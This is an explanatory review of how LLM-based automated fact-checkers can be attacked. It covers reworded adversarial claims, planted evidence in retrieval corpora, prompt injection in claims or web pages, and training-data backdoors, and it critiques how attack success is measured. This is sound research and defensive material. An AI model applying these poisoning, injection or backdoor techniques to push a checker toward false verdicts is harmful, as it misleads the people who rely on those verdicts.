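# How Automated Fact-Checkers Can Be Manipulated: Adversarial Claims, Planted Evidence and Backdoor Triggers

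## How an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict and where it can be attacked

An automated fact-checker is software that takes a claim, gathers evidence about it and returns a verdict, often with a written justification. Interest in such software grew because checking by hand is slow. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a professional can spend hours or days on one claim. In most current systems, a large language model reads the evidence and picks a label, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Some systems add a fourth label, "conflicting evidence". Anyone who wants a false claim to be accepted, or a true report to look false, has a reason to interfere with this process.

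### One claim through the pipeline

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on fact-checkers, uses the false claim "New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening" as an example.

The first stage is claim detection, which picks out statements worth checking. Guo and colleagues describe two tests: whether the public would want to know the truth, and whether available evidence could settle it. "Water is wet" fails the first and "cubist art is beautiful" fails the second. The gardening claim passes both, since plenty of people grow vegetables and anyone can read the bill. Research systems often skip this stage and start with a given claim. Attackers have mostly ignored it too. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published attacks by whether they target evidence retrieval or verdict prediction.

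Next the checker looks for evidence in its knowledge base, which may be a fixed collection of documents or the open web. For a fixed collection, the common method is to turn every document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker embeds the search query in the same way and compares. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a document $T$ for a query $Q$ is

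$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the models that produce the embeddings and Sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. The checker keeps the $k$ documents with the highest scores and discards the rest.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the gardening claim becomes (0.8, 0.6), a news report on the bill (0.6, 0.8), a page of planting tips (1, 0) and a rugby report (−0.6, 0.8). The documents' cosine similarities to the claim are 0.96, 0.8 and 0. With $k = 2$, the language model receives the news report and the planting tips but not the rugby report. In practice $k$ is also small. The checkers that He and colleagues attacked keep the five nearest documents for each query, as does the newer system from Chen, He and Li's *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026).

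Because this score doesn't measure truth, a blog post that repeats a false claim in the same words may well outrank the bill itself, which is in legal language. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems assume their source is trustworthy and treat a claim as true when it agrees with whatever that source returns.

The model then reads the claim alongside the retrieved passages and chooses a verdict. In He and colleagues' example, the checker labels the gardening claim "refuted", with the justification that the bill puts minor limits on community gardening but leaves people free to grow food for themselves and to trade it. A justification can be convincing without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues call these two qualities plausibility and faithfulness, and a reader can judge only plausibility.

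### Checkers that split the claim

The simplest fact-checkers search once, using the claim as the query. In an agentic fact-checker, language-model agents split the claim into sub-questions, search on each and combine the answers. InFact, one such system, writes its sub-questions at the start and works through them in order. For the gardening claim, these might include whether the bill explicitly bans gardening and how the public has reacted to the bill. The first question matters far more to the verdict.

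*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker of the same name that plans its own searches rather than following a fixed list of questions. It runs the searches, summarises the results, uses the summary to reason about the claim, and picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", it plans new searches, for up to three rounds. It writes the justification after the last round. When DEFAME searches the live web, it takes the top three pages for each query and excludes major fact-checking sites and any pages published after the claim. These exclusions keep tests fair by preventing the checker from looking up the answer. They also remove some of the pages most likely to contradict planted evidence, so a deployed checker that kept the fact-checking sites might be harder to fool than the tested version.

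Splitting a claim into sub-questions can make the attacker's job harder. Each sub-question is a separate query with its own short list of results, and a document worded to match the whole claim may not appear in any of those lists. He et al. give the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted document in which the actor's friends confirm the letter closely matches the claim. But it contains little about who first published the story, and a search on that sub-question without planted documents leads to Scoopertino, a satirical Apple news site.

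### The benchmarks, and accuracy with no attacker

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is one of two collections of claims that recur throughout the research. It contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Each is labelled supported, refuted or not enough information, according to the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles. The claims are short and artificial, which makes them convenient for large experiments but unlike most of what people share online.

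*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) takes 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined and pairs each with questions, answers from the web, a justification and one of four verdicts. Each claim also has its own knowledge base, which mixes useful web documents with distractors so that researchers can imitate a web search and repeat it exactly.

In the 500-claim development split of AVeriTeC, which most attack studies of agentic checkers use, 305 claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. GPT-4o with no evidence scored 53.2%, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). The best configuration that Chen and colleagues tested in October 2026 reached 76.9%, though none of these systems ran on the strongest models of late 2026. Earlier systems in their comparison scored 54.2% to 72.8% when they found their own evidence, and over 81.6%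 when they were given evidence that human annotators had chosen. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on retrieval, and when a system searches the open web, strangers can publish pages that it may retrieve.

Models also make mistakes when reading the evidence, and even without an attack they don't reliably distinguish "refuted" from "not enough evidence". In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same passages for 300 AVeriTeC claims, deliberately sampled to include more "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" cases. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family was right on only 156 because it abstained far more often. When the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims, the models still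 gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims.

### Four points of entry

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by whether they happen during training or after deployment. Once a fact-checker is deployed, an attacker can manipulate the claim or the evidence, or hide instructions in either. The remaining route, tampering with the model's training data or weights, is available before deployment.

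The claim is the easiest part for an attacker to reach, because whoever writes a false post chooses its words. An adversarial claim is one that an attacker has reworded to draw a wrong verdict while still asserting the same thing. The attacker needs no access to the checker, though being able to submit drafts and read the verdicts helps. The attack normally affects one claim at a time, but a universal adversarial trigger, a phrase found by search, can mislead an untampered model on many inputs. Rewording can disrupt both retrieval and judgement, because the claim often serves as the search query too. If an attacker changes "New Zealand's new Food Bill" to "a new law", the retriever may return documents about another country, though the vaguer sentence may no longer make the same claim. Most of the research so far has focused on claims, with Liu and colleagues counting 38 attacks on them and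 13 on evidence.

Evidence poisoning means adding or altering documents in the knowledge base so that the checker reaches the attacker's verdict. The attacker has to be able to write somewhere the checker will look. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a web page or, as an insider, add a file to a company's private collection. AVeriTeC's knowledge bases draw on 397,491 sources, by He and colleagues' count, and some of those are platforms where any user can post. The document must be in place before the checker searches. According to Zou and colleagues, it must also score high enough for the retriever to pick it, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. These two requirements can conflict, since a document that merely repeats the query is easy to retrieve but may not persuade the model. Because the text has to match particular queries, an attacker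 usually prepares it for one claim, so targeting ten claims takes roughly ten times the work.

Prompt injection is text in a claim or document that gives the model instructions instead of information. It can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it must assess as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The attacker needs the same access, at the same stage, as for submitting a claim or planting a document. An instruction in a claim goes straight to the model. One in a web page must be retrieved first, but it can affect every claim whose search brings up that page.

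The last route is to attack the model itself. A backdoor is behaviour planted through a model's training data or weights that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, style or topic. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies some training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, for instance as a supplier. Both happen before the checker goes into service, possibly long before. One successful backdoor covers every later claim that contains the trigger, whereas the other routes mostly do not scale this way.

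How realistic it is to tamper with training depends on how the checker was built. Zou and colleagues argue that it is hard when a system uses a model released by a company like Meta or Google. That argument is reasonable for DEFAME, whose developers do no training of their own, but weaker for HerO, another checker, whose developers further trained an open Llama model on AVeriTeC's training claims. Developers have to trust the source of every dataset they add and every model they download.

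### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

He and colleagues count an attack as successful if it turns a verdict into its opposite. The attacker may want the checker to label a false claim "supported", such as "New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening", or to label a true one "refuted". The two goals are equally important in principle, but AVeriTeC's development split has 305 refuted claims and 122 supported ones, so an average over both probably reflects attacks on false claims more than attacks on true ones.

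An attacker may also try only to force a "not enough evidence" verdict. This may be enough for someone spreading a falsehood, because it removes the "refuted" label, and it can take less effort. In FEVER's guidelines, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" as not enough information even if they had a sentence calling her Colombian, since people can hold two nationalities. Only something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship, would refute the claim. If a verdict depends on one such sentence, an attacker who removes it or crowds it out of the top five doesn't need to fabricate evidence for the claim. Against DEFAME, the effect would have to last through three rounds of searching.

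Studies also differ in how much access they give the attacker. Black-box access normally means that the attacker can submit claims and read the answers but cannot see the system's internals, and He and colleagues use the term in that sense. Their attacker asks the checker about the claim beforehand and reads the justification, which shows what the verdict depended on. For the gardening claim, that was the freedom to grow food for personal use, so a planted document would be most effective if it contradicted that point. Attackers can also test claims in advance on public chatbots that answer questions about posts on X. Zou and colleagues use "black-box" for a much weaker attacker, who must write the documents without being able to query either the retriever or the language model. Their "white-box" attacker knows the retriever's parameters, which is plausible when the retriever is free to download.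 Any comparison of the two papers' "black-box" results has to account for their different definitions of the term.

### How studies count success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked claims whose verdict changes in the way the attacker wants. Suppose a checker correctly refutes 200 false claims, and after an attack it labels 60 of them supported, 30 not enough evidence, 10 conflicting and 100 refuted. If the attacker wanted the claims labelled supported, the ASR is 60 out of 200, or 30%. If the attacker wanted "not enough evidence", it is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The system fail rate, which He and colleagues also report, counts any wrong verdict and would be 50% here.

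The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which claims are counted. He et al. attack only claims that the checker judged correctly beforehand, which for DEFAME left 269 of 500. If an attack reversed 100 of those verdicts, the ASR would be 37% over the attacked claims and 20% over all 500. Some verdicts also change without an attack, so an ASR of a few per cent means little unless this variation is measured. Pavlíček et al. measured it by asking the same model about the same claim five times, shuffling the passages each time.

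Clean accuracy is a backdoored model's accuracy on inputs that contain no trigger. If a checker gets 375 of 500 ordinary claims right before the tampering and 373 after, its clean accuracy falls from 75% to 74.6%, and a developer who tests it on the usual benchmark would not notice the change. For comparison, Chen and colleagues' 95% confidence interval around a score of 74.8% runs from 71.0% to 78.6%.

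The poisoning rate is the share of items that are malicious, but researchers calculate it from three different totals. For He and colleagues, the total is the evidence for one claim, which averages 823 clean documents, so a rate of 1% means about eight planted documents and 8% means about 66. Zou and colleagues add five texts for each target question to a whole corpus of 2,681,468, which is a rate of about 0.0002%. Five documents among one claim's 823 would be 0.6%, about three thousand times as high. For backdoors, the total is the training set, so 31 malicious examples among AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims would be 1%. Those 31 examples, if they work, affect every claim that contains the trigger, while He and colleagues' eight documents affect only one claim.

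## When a reworded claim counts as a successful attack

*Reign Over Me* is an American film from 2007, so a checker should refute the claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010". If someone deletes the last three words, the checker should support the remaining claim. Both verdicts would be correct, because the edit removed the false date. An attack success rate that counts every changed verdict would still count this edit as a success.

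An adversarial claim must assert the same thing as the original. Someone has to check each rewording for this, and Liu and colleagues found that attack studies are inconsistent in reporting whether the meaning stayed the same.

### Earlier corrections to the success rate

The problem is older than rewriting by large language models. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks that fool text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. One attack changed a review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also have judged the new wording negative. When the researchers enforced stricter limits on changes to meaning and grammar, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

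In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues proposed measuring an attack on fact-checkers by its potency, which is the average failure rate of the tested systems multiplied by the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled. An attack that paraphrased FEVER claims caused the highest average failure rate in their comparison, 65.64%. But only 34% of its claims were grammatical and correctly labelled, so its potency was 22.32%, below the 43.46% for unaltered claims.

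Potency applies one correction to the whole batch, which works only if valid and invalid rewrites fool the checker equally often. If 50 of 100 rewrites fool the checker and half of the 100 are valid, the corrected rate is 25%. But if the 50 that worked are exactly the 50 invalid ones, the real rate is zero. Someone has to examine the successful rewrites to find this out. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human judges, which is accurate but expensive, and calls the result "real ASR".

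### How AtomEval decides

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the check for false claims. Its criterion is proposition preservation, meaning the original false proposition must still be recoverable from the rewrite.

The method first splits the original claim into atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and modifiers. Modifiers are details that can decide whether the statement is true, such as dates, places, quantities, negation and words like "only". The film claim could be one atom, with "Reign Over Me" as the subject, "is" as the relation, "film" as the object, and "American" and "made in 2010" as modifiers. The researchers trained a language model on 2,000 hand-annotated examples to do the splitting. Human judges accepted 376 of its 400 test outputs, compared with 260 for GPT-4.1 using only a prompt.

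Next, a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, decides whether each atom follows from the rewrite. Coded rules also check that dates, quantities, months and words of exclusivity still match. Let $A(C)$ be the atoms of the original claim $C$, and let $\mathrm{Pres}(a,C')$ be 1 if atom $a$ survives both checks in the rewrite $C'$ and 0 if it doesn't. The validity gate is

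$$\mathcal{H}(C,C') = \prod_{a \in A(C)} \mathrm{Pres}(a,C')$$

so a single lost atom brings the result to 0. The test runs in one direction: a rewrite must keep the original proposition, but it can add to it.

Both success rates start from the $N$ false claims that the checker correctly refuted before the attack. The ASR is the share whose rewrites receive any verdict other than "refuted". The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) is the share whose rewrites do that and also pass the gate:

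$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

$$\mathrm{VASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i h_i$$

Here $FV(C'_i,E_i)$ is the verdict on rewrite $i$ given the evidence $E_i$, $y_i$ is the correct verdict, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Cen and colleagues had two language models rewrite the film claim. Mistral-7B's version dated the film to 2007 and added that some insiders thought the filming took place in 2005. GPT-4.1's version attributed the claim to insider reports, but kept the American origin and the year 2010. Both rewrites changed the verdict, so the ASR over the two is 100%. Mistral's version fails the gate because it drops the year 2010, while GPT-4.1's version passes, so the VASR is 50%. Mistral's version gives the right year, so the checker was arguably correct to stop refuting it.

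### How many attacks survive

The full test used 400 refuted claims from FEVER. Each rewriter produced one version of each claim by each of five methods, for 4,000 rewrites in all:

- Colloquial rewriting changes the vocabulary or makes the claim conversational.
- Complex rewriting adds further propositions, reasoning about time or ambiguous names.
- Fact mixing blends in facts from other contexts.
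- Omission removes or weakens details.
- Unsupported addition inserts a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't mention.

The attacks targeted two verifiers, models that receive a claim with its evidence and return only a verdict. One was built on Gemma-7B and the other on BERT, a much smaller and older model, and both were trained further on FEVER. The Gemma-7B verifier had correctly refuted 375 of the original claims and the BERT verifier 331. The percentages below are shares of those totals.

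| Method | Rewriter | Gemma-7B ASR | Gemma-7B VASR | BERT ASR | BERT VASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial | GPT-4.1 | 17.07 | 2.40 | 12.69 | 10.27 |
| Colloquial | Mistral-7B | 40.53 | 4.80 | 25.68 | 9.67 |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.00 | 7.47 | 57.10 | 51.66 |
| Complex | Mistral-7B | 68.27 | 8.80 | 90.03 | 15.11 |
| Fact mixing | GPT-4.1 | 16.53 | 8.27 | 31.12 | 13.29 |
| Fact mixing | Mistral-7B | 37.07 | 4.27 | 58.61 | 14.20 |
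| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.07 | 2.13 | 25.08 | 1.51 |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 78.40 | 0.27 | 49.85 | 0.00 |
| Unsupported addition | GPT-4.1 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| Unsupported addition | Mistral-7B | 41.87 | 6.67 | 38.97 | 12.69 |

Mistral's omission rewrites changed Gemma-7B's verdict on 294 of 375 claims, but only one of those 294 rewrites kept the original proposition. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites changed BERT's verdict on 189 claims, and 171 of those rewrites kept the original proposition. Across the table, about 24% of verdict changes (642 of 2,644) came from rewrites that kept it.

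The correction also reverses some comparisons. Against BERT, Mistral's complex rewrites have a higher ASR than GPT-4.1's (90% vs. 57%) but a lower VASR (15% vs. 52%). On GPT-4.1's colloquial rewrites, Gemma-7B appears to be a weaker verifier than BERT, but once the gate removes the invalid rewrites, BERT's failure rate is about four times Gemma-7B's.

The reliability of these figures depends on the gate's accuracy. Two expert annotators labelled 400 of the rewrites, and the gate's decisions matched their final labels 87.5% of the time. It erred mostly by accepting invalid rewrites. The annotators judged about 40 of the 210 rewrites it accepted to be invalid, while it rejected only about 10 of the 180 they judged valid. VASR therefore probably still overstates valid attacks a little, and wrongful rejections are very unlikely to explain why 293 of Mistral's 294 omission successes failed the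 gate.

GPT-4.1's 51.66% success rate against BERT is more questionable. Another claim in the test was "Danger UXB is a desk", although *Danger UXB* is a British television series from 1979. GPT-4.1's complex rewrite described Danger UXB as a type of desk that shares its name with the series. Cen and colleagues count this as valid because it still says that Danger UXB is a desk. But the rewritten sentence is no longer about the series, so an article on the series doesn't refute it, and "not enough evidence" would be a reasonable verdict. Ambiguous names are one of the method's techniques, and AtomEval's diagnostic labels don't include a change of referent, so it is unclear how many of the 171 successes depend on one.

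### Why similarity and fluency filters miss the difference

Attack studies often screen rewrites with automatic measures that take fewer resources. Two examples are the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten sentences, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and tends to be low for fluent text. Cen and colleagues tried both as filters. Of GPT-4.1's 154 successful omission rewrites against Gemma-7B, 151 passed the similarity filter but only 8 passed the validity gate. Of Mistral's 298 successful complex rewrites against BERT, 296 passed the fluency filter but only 50 passed the gate.

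An embedding summarises a whole sentence, so replacing 2010 with 2007 changes it very little, even though the year decides whether the claim is true. Morris and colleagues warn that human judges may also call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, and recommend asking directly whether the meaning is the same. Perplexity is even less relevant, because it measures fluency and a fluent sentence can have any meaning.

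The similarity filter's threshold of 0.65 was lenient, but raising it would tend to remove valid attacks before invalid ones. Against BERT, GPT-4.1's successful omission rewrites had an average similarity of 0.840 to the original claims, and 78 of the 83 were invalid. Its successful complex rewrites averaged 0.803, and most were valid.

A small repair test suggests that the invalid attacks worked mostly because they changed the claim's meaning. The researchers took 40 rewrites that had fooled a verifier but failed the gate, 20 for each verifier, and had GPT-4.1 restore the lost content with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed the gate, but only 9 still fooled the verifier, 7 of them against BERT. GPT-4.1 was not told to keep the verifier fooled, so a rewriter given both goals might manage more than 9.

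### Dropped dates, hedges and reported speech

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. For example, if a rewrite of a false claim about *Reign Over Me* drops the phrase "made in 2010", the remaining sentence is true, so the rewrite can't count as an attack on the original.

AtomEval is stricter, because it also rejects rewrites that are vaguer than the original but still false. GPT-4.1 turned the desk claim into "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture", which fails the gate. The verifier correctly refuted this rewrite, but if it had been fooled, VASR would not have counted the error. A low VASR therefore means that few attacks fooled the verifier while preserving the original proposition, and the verifier may still have made other mistakes.

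*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used a looser test, which the furniture claim would pass. Annotators identified the central assertion of each rewrite and checked whether the evidence still led to the original verdict. After this check of 690 rewrites, the researchers kept 15 of 23 persuasion techniques. Rewrites made with those 15 preserved the verdict 90.22% of the time. The test shows that a false claim is still false after rewording, but it doesn't show that the claim still makes the same false assertion.

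Readers can sometimes get details from a claim's context that its wording leaves out. If a post says that unemployment doubled "this year", anyone who can see the post's date knows which year it means. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe how AVeriTeC includes each claim's date, speaker and location, which a checker could use in the same way, but AtomEval compares only the original and reworded sentences.

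Hedging is harder to classify. "Reign Over Me may have been made in 2010" doesn't entail that it was, so by the strict definition the rewording doesn't preserve the original proposition. But it keeps the year, and AtomEval's coded rules don't check for words like "may", so the decision depends entirely on the inference model. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) asked ten people about each of 642 news sentences whether the event it described had happened or would happen. All ten rated the event possible for the statement that some people "could become hostages", but six chose "unknown" for the statement that Iraq "could start hostilities" with Israel. The same hedge can leave readers with different degrees of belief, but the gate allows only a yes or no.

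Hedged evidence causes similar trouble. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to write claims that would defeat fact-checkers. Kim and Allan's entry, described in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (2019), included the claim that the mathematician Arnold Droz-Farny proved a certain theorem in 1899. According to Wikipedia, he stated the theorem that year, but it was not clear whether he had a proof. Kim and Allan labelled the claim "not enough evidence". The competition's annotators rejected 85% of their claims of this type, including this one, because they thought the label was wrong. When people disagree about the correct verdict, it is hard to say whether a checker has been fooled.

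GPT-4.1's rewrite of the film claim uses reported speech. "Insiders report that X" can be true when X is false, so a checker could reasonably judge either the report or X. The verdict should be "refuted" if it judges X, but "not enough evidence" if it judges the report, because the evidence that Cen and colleagues quote doesn't mention insiders. "Supported" is wrong in both cases. But the ASR formula counts any verdict except "refuted" as a successful attack, so it counts "not enough evidence" even when the checker has correctly judged the report. On the open web, an attacker could also make the reworded claim literally true by publishing the report first.

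Counting such rewrites as valid fits the way people usually read. De Marneffe and colleagues looked at 78 sentences in which somebody said or reported an event, with no added "may" or "could". In 73 of them, readers treated it as certain that the event had or had not happened. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, showed people the sentence "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise". They rated the conclusion that the GAO was unwilling to compromise at 1.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Both studies used general prose, much of it about named officials and companies, and readers may well trust anonymous insiders less.

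The gate's inference model may be too quick to treat reported statements as true. Ross and Pavlick found that a BERT inference model exaggerated people's tendency to do this, treating such statements as true with near certainty. AtomEval uses a later model, DeBERTa, whose training included the same collection of inference examples. If DeBERTa has the same bias, it will pass attributed claims too easily, which would fit the gate's tendency to accept too much. A separate audit of rewrites containing reported speech would show whether it has this bias.

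### When a weaker claim serves the attacker just as well

A propagandist may not care whether a rewrite preserves the original proposition. For example, the claim that New Zealand's Food Bill bans gardening is false, but "The Food Bill restricts gardening" is arguably true, since the bill put minor limits on community gardening. If a checker labels the second sentence "supported" and readers then believe there is a ban, the propagandist has succeeded, but VASR does not count the attack as a success. This objection is reasonable, though how far a verdict changes what readers believe is a separate empirical question.

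A claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit on logical methods. Splitting a claim into atoms may keep its truth conditions but lose what it suggests to readers, so AtomEval can't be expected to detect claims that mislead in this way.

Some verdict schemes have a label for claims that are accurate but misleading. *Fact-check?* (2026) had the AI search engine Perplexity check social-media posts. Under its instructions, missing context didn't make a central claim false, but Perplexity could give the stricter label "mixed" to posts that were accurate but materially misleading. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict covers cherry-picking as well as conflicting evidence. Such labels are hard to apply, however. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models are much less reliable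 at identifying how a message misleads when the answer depends on something the message omits.

The uncorrected ASR is still flawed, because many of the rewrites it counts would be useless to a propagandist. For the desk claim, GPT-4.1's omission rewrite said only that *Danger UXB* was a television series, and Mistral's was a vague sentence about explosives equipment that didn't name the series. Both changed the verdict. AtomEval's diagnostics flag 133 of Mistral's 293 invalid omission successes against Gemma-7B as having replaced the false content with something the evidence supports. Neither ASR nor VASR measures whether a half-truth misleads people. To measure that, researchers would have to show readers the rewrite and ask what they now believe.

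### Older verifiers and a single attempt

AtomEval's percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often current fact-checkers fail. BERT dates from 2018 and Gemma-7B from 2024, and a stronger model might recognize more of the valid rewrites as false. All the claims were short, false and in English, so the results provide little evidence about long posts or attempts to make true claims look false.

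The attacker was also limited, because the rewriter saw the evidence but wrote each version only once, without learning the verdict. Someone who can submit drafts to a checker would keep trying, which might raise VASR considerably. The evidence was also fixed, so a rewrite could not mislead the checker by steering its search to the wrong documents. DECEIVE-AFC, another attack from 2026, targets checkers that search for their own evidence, and it applies its own validity checks.

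## Claims reworded to change the verdict

Rewording a claim can disrupt a checker as it reads the claim, searches for evidence or reasons about what it has found. Entrants in the 2019 FEVER 2.0 competition targeted all three steps. Liu and colleagues describe Kim and Allan's entry, which replaced names with general words, such as "university" for "Harvard University", and so left the checker with few specific terms to search for. Another attack, Fact Mixing, used GPT-2, an early language model, to blend facts from several sources into one fluent claim. The tested systems had a FEVER score of zero against Fact Mixing. The score counts a correct label only if the system also retrieves a complete set of evidence.

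Some of these claims would fail the validity tests in the previous section, since a sentence about "a university" is no longer about Harvard. Later attacks are mostly designed to preserve the claim's meaning.

### Misspellings and look-alike letters

The easiest attack is to misspell words in the claim. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a misspelled word splits into different tokens from the correct one. A person can easily read "M3xican", but a model may not connect it with "Mexican" in the evidence.

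In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 16 kinds of small change to FEVER claims. Some swap, repeat or delete letters. Others spell words as they sound, or replace letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets or with digits and symbols (LEET). The researchers gave the altered claims, with unaltered evidence, to BERT and to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models did not have to search for evidence, so any loss of accuracy came from reading the claim and comparing it with the evidence.

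Given instructions but no worked examples, Mistral-7B was right on 72.7% of the original claims. Its accuracy fell to 67.0% with typing errors, 62.6% with the heavier level of look-alike letters and 46.6% with the heavier level of LEET. The accuracy of BERT, which the researchers had trained on FEVER, fell further, from 94.0% to 75.0% with typing errors and 48.7% with the heavier level of LEET.

In most of the results without worked examples, their attack success rate (ASR) equals the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. When swapped letters took Mistral from 72.7% to 65.7%, the ASR was 9.7%. This is a net figure, so each verdict the edit corrects cancels out one it makes wrong. The mildest edits also seem more harmful than they should be. BERT's accuracy fell to between 81% and 82% whether the edit introduced contractions, removed them or wrote numbers as words, although most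 short FEVER claims contain nothing for such edits to change. Part of that fall may come from how the researchers built the altered test sets.

In many of the errors, the model answered "not enough evidence". Look-alike letters in a true claim about wrestling matches at SummerSlam changed the verdict of all three language models from "supported" to "not enough evidence". Swapped letters in the false claim that LinkedIn is based in Russia made Llama answer "supported" and Mistral and Gemma answer "not enough evidence". Either answer would be enough for an attacker who only wants to remove a "refuted" label.

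### Searches that miss the evidence

Some search methods can fail when a claim is phrased conversationally. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) rewrote FEVER claims in the way people talk. The false claim that *Kung Fu Panda* reached theatres in 2006 became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006." A dialogue model wrote hundreds of candidates for each claim, and filters removed those that copied the original, lost its names or failed an inference test, leaving only about 6%. Annotators then checked the supported and refuted claims in the test set by hand.

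A retriever that matches the claim's words against Wikipedia found 90.0% of the relevant documents for the original claims and 72.2% for the colloquial ones. It searched for filler words too, so "yes" brought up a band and an album of that name. For a retriever that compares embeddings, the share fell only from 84.0% to 79.6%. A chatty style would therefore probably hurt a modern checker less than the larger drop suggests.

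Judging the claim also became harder. When Kim and colleagues supplied the correct evidence, the better of their two verifiers labelled 77.5% of the FEVER claims correctly but only 67.7% of the colloquial ones, even though they had trained it on each style separately. Faulty labels may account for some of the gap. In a sample of the rewritten claims, people agreed with the assigned label 82% of the time, compared with 96% for FEVER. However, the hand-checking should have removed many of these errors from the test set.

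Propaganda techniques can do more damage than small talk. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to rewrite about 14,000 claims with slogans, appeals to patriotism, deliberate vagueness and other techniques. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a benchmark with longer claims and evidence that includes tables.

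The researchers tested search and judgement separately, so the results show how much each technique harms each one. The table gives some of the FEVER results. The "accepted" columns show the percentage of previously rejected false claims that the verifier accepted as true after the rewrite. The verifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The "lost" columns show the fall, in percentage points, in the share of the needed evidence that appeared among the top five Wikipedia articles. BM25 searches by matching words, and Contriever by comparing embeddings.

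| Technique | Accepted, no evidence given | Accepted, correct evidence given | Lost by BM25 | Lost by Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | 73 | 38 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Slogan | 74 | 7 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Flag waving | 51 | 10 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Repetition | 33 | 25 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Red herring (unrelated topic) | 22 | 1 | 14.2 | 2.7 |

Vague wording badly harms both stages. One false claim in the study said that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate. The rewrite mentions only "the species" and "approximately one and a half months", so neither a search engine nor a reader could identify the plover from it. The study's annotators might still have accepted the rewrite because they already had the right evidence. AtomEval would probably reject it because it no longer names the bird.

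### Wrong verdicts despite the right evidence

Repetition affects the reasoning but hardly affects the search, since it mostly adds words that the claim already contains. In one example, the rewrite contained the title "The Hunger Games" three times, followed by the original assertion that it was a series of three films. According to the evidence, there were four. RoBERTa rejected the original claim but accepted the repetitive one, which is a clear error because the false assertion was unchanged.

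Most techniques were much less effective when the verifier had the right evidence. A technique picked at random got 7% of the rejected FEVER claims accepted, and 4% of those from FEVEROUS. Without evidence, both figures were above 30%. The researchers also simulated an attacker who could see how confident the verifier was and choose the most damaging of 15 rewrites for each claim. Even when the verifier had the right evidence, that attacker succeeded on 75.9% of the FEVER claims and 43.4% of the FEVEROUS claims.

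These worst-case figures are probably too high. In the hand-checked sample, about 10% of the rewrites no longer had the original verdict. If these errors were independent, nearly four claims in five would have at least one faulty rewrite among their 15, and an attacker who selects for wrong verdicts would tend to pick the faulty ones. One of the published successes also seems to depend on a wrong label. FEVER marks the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record as false, but the evidence quoted beside it calls the album her "fourth studio album and third major-label record".

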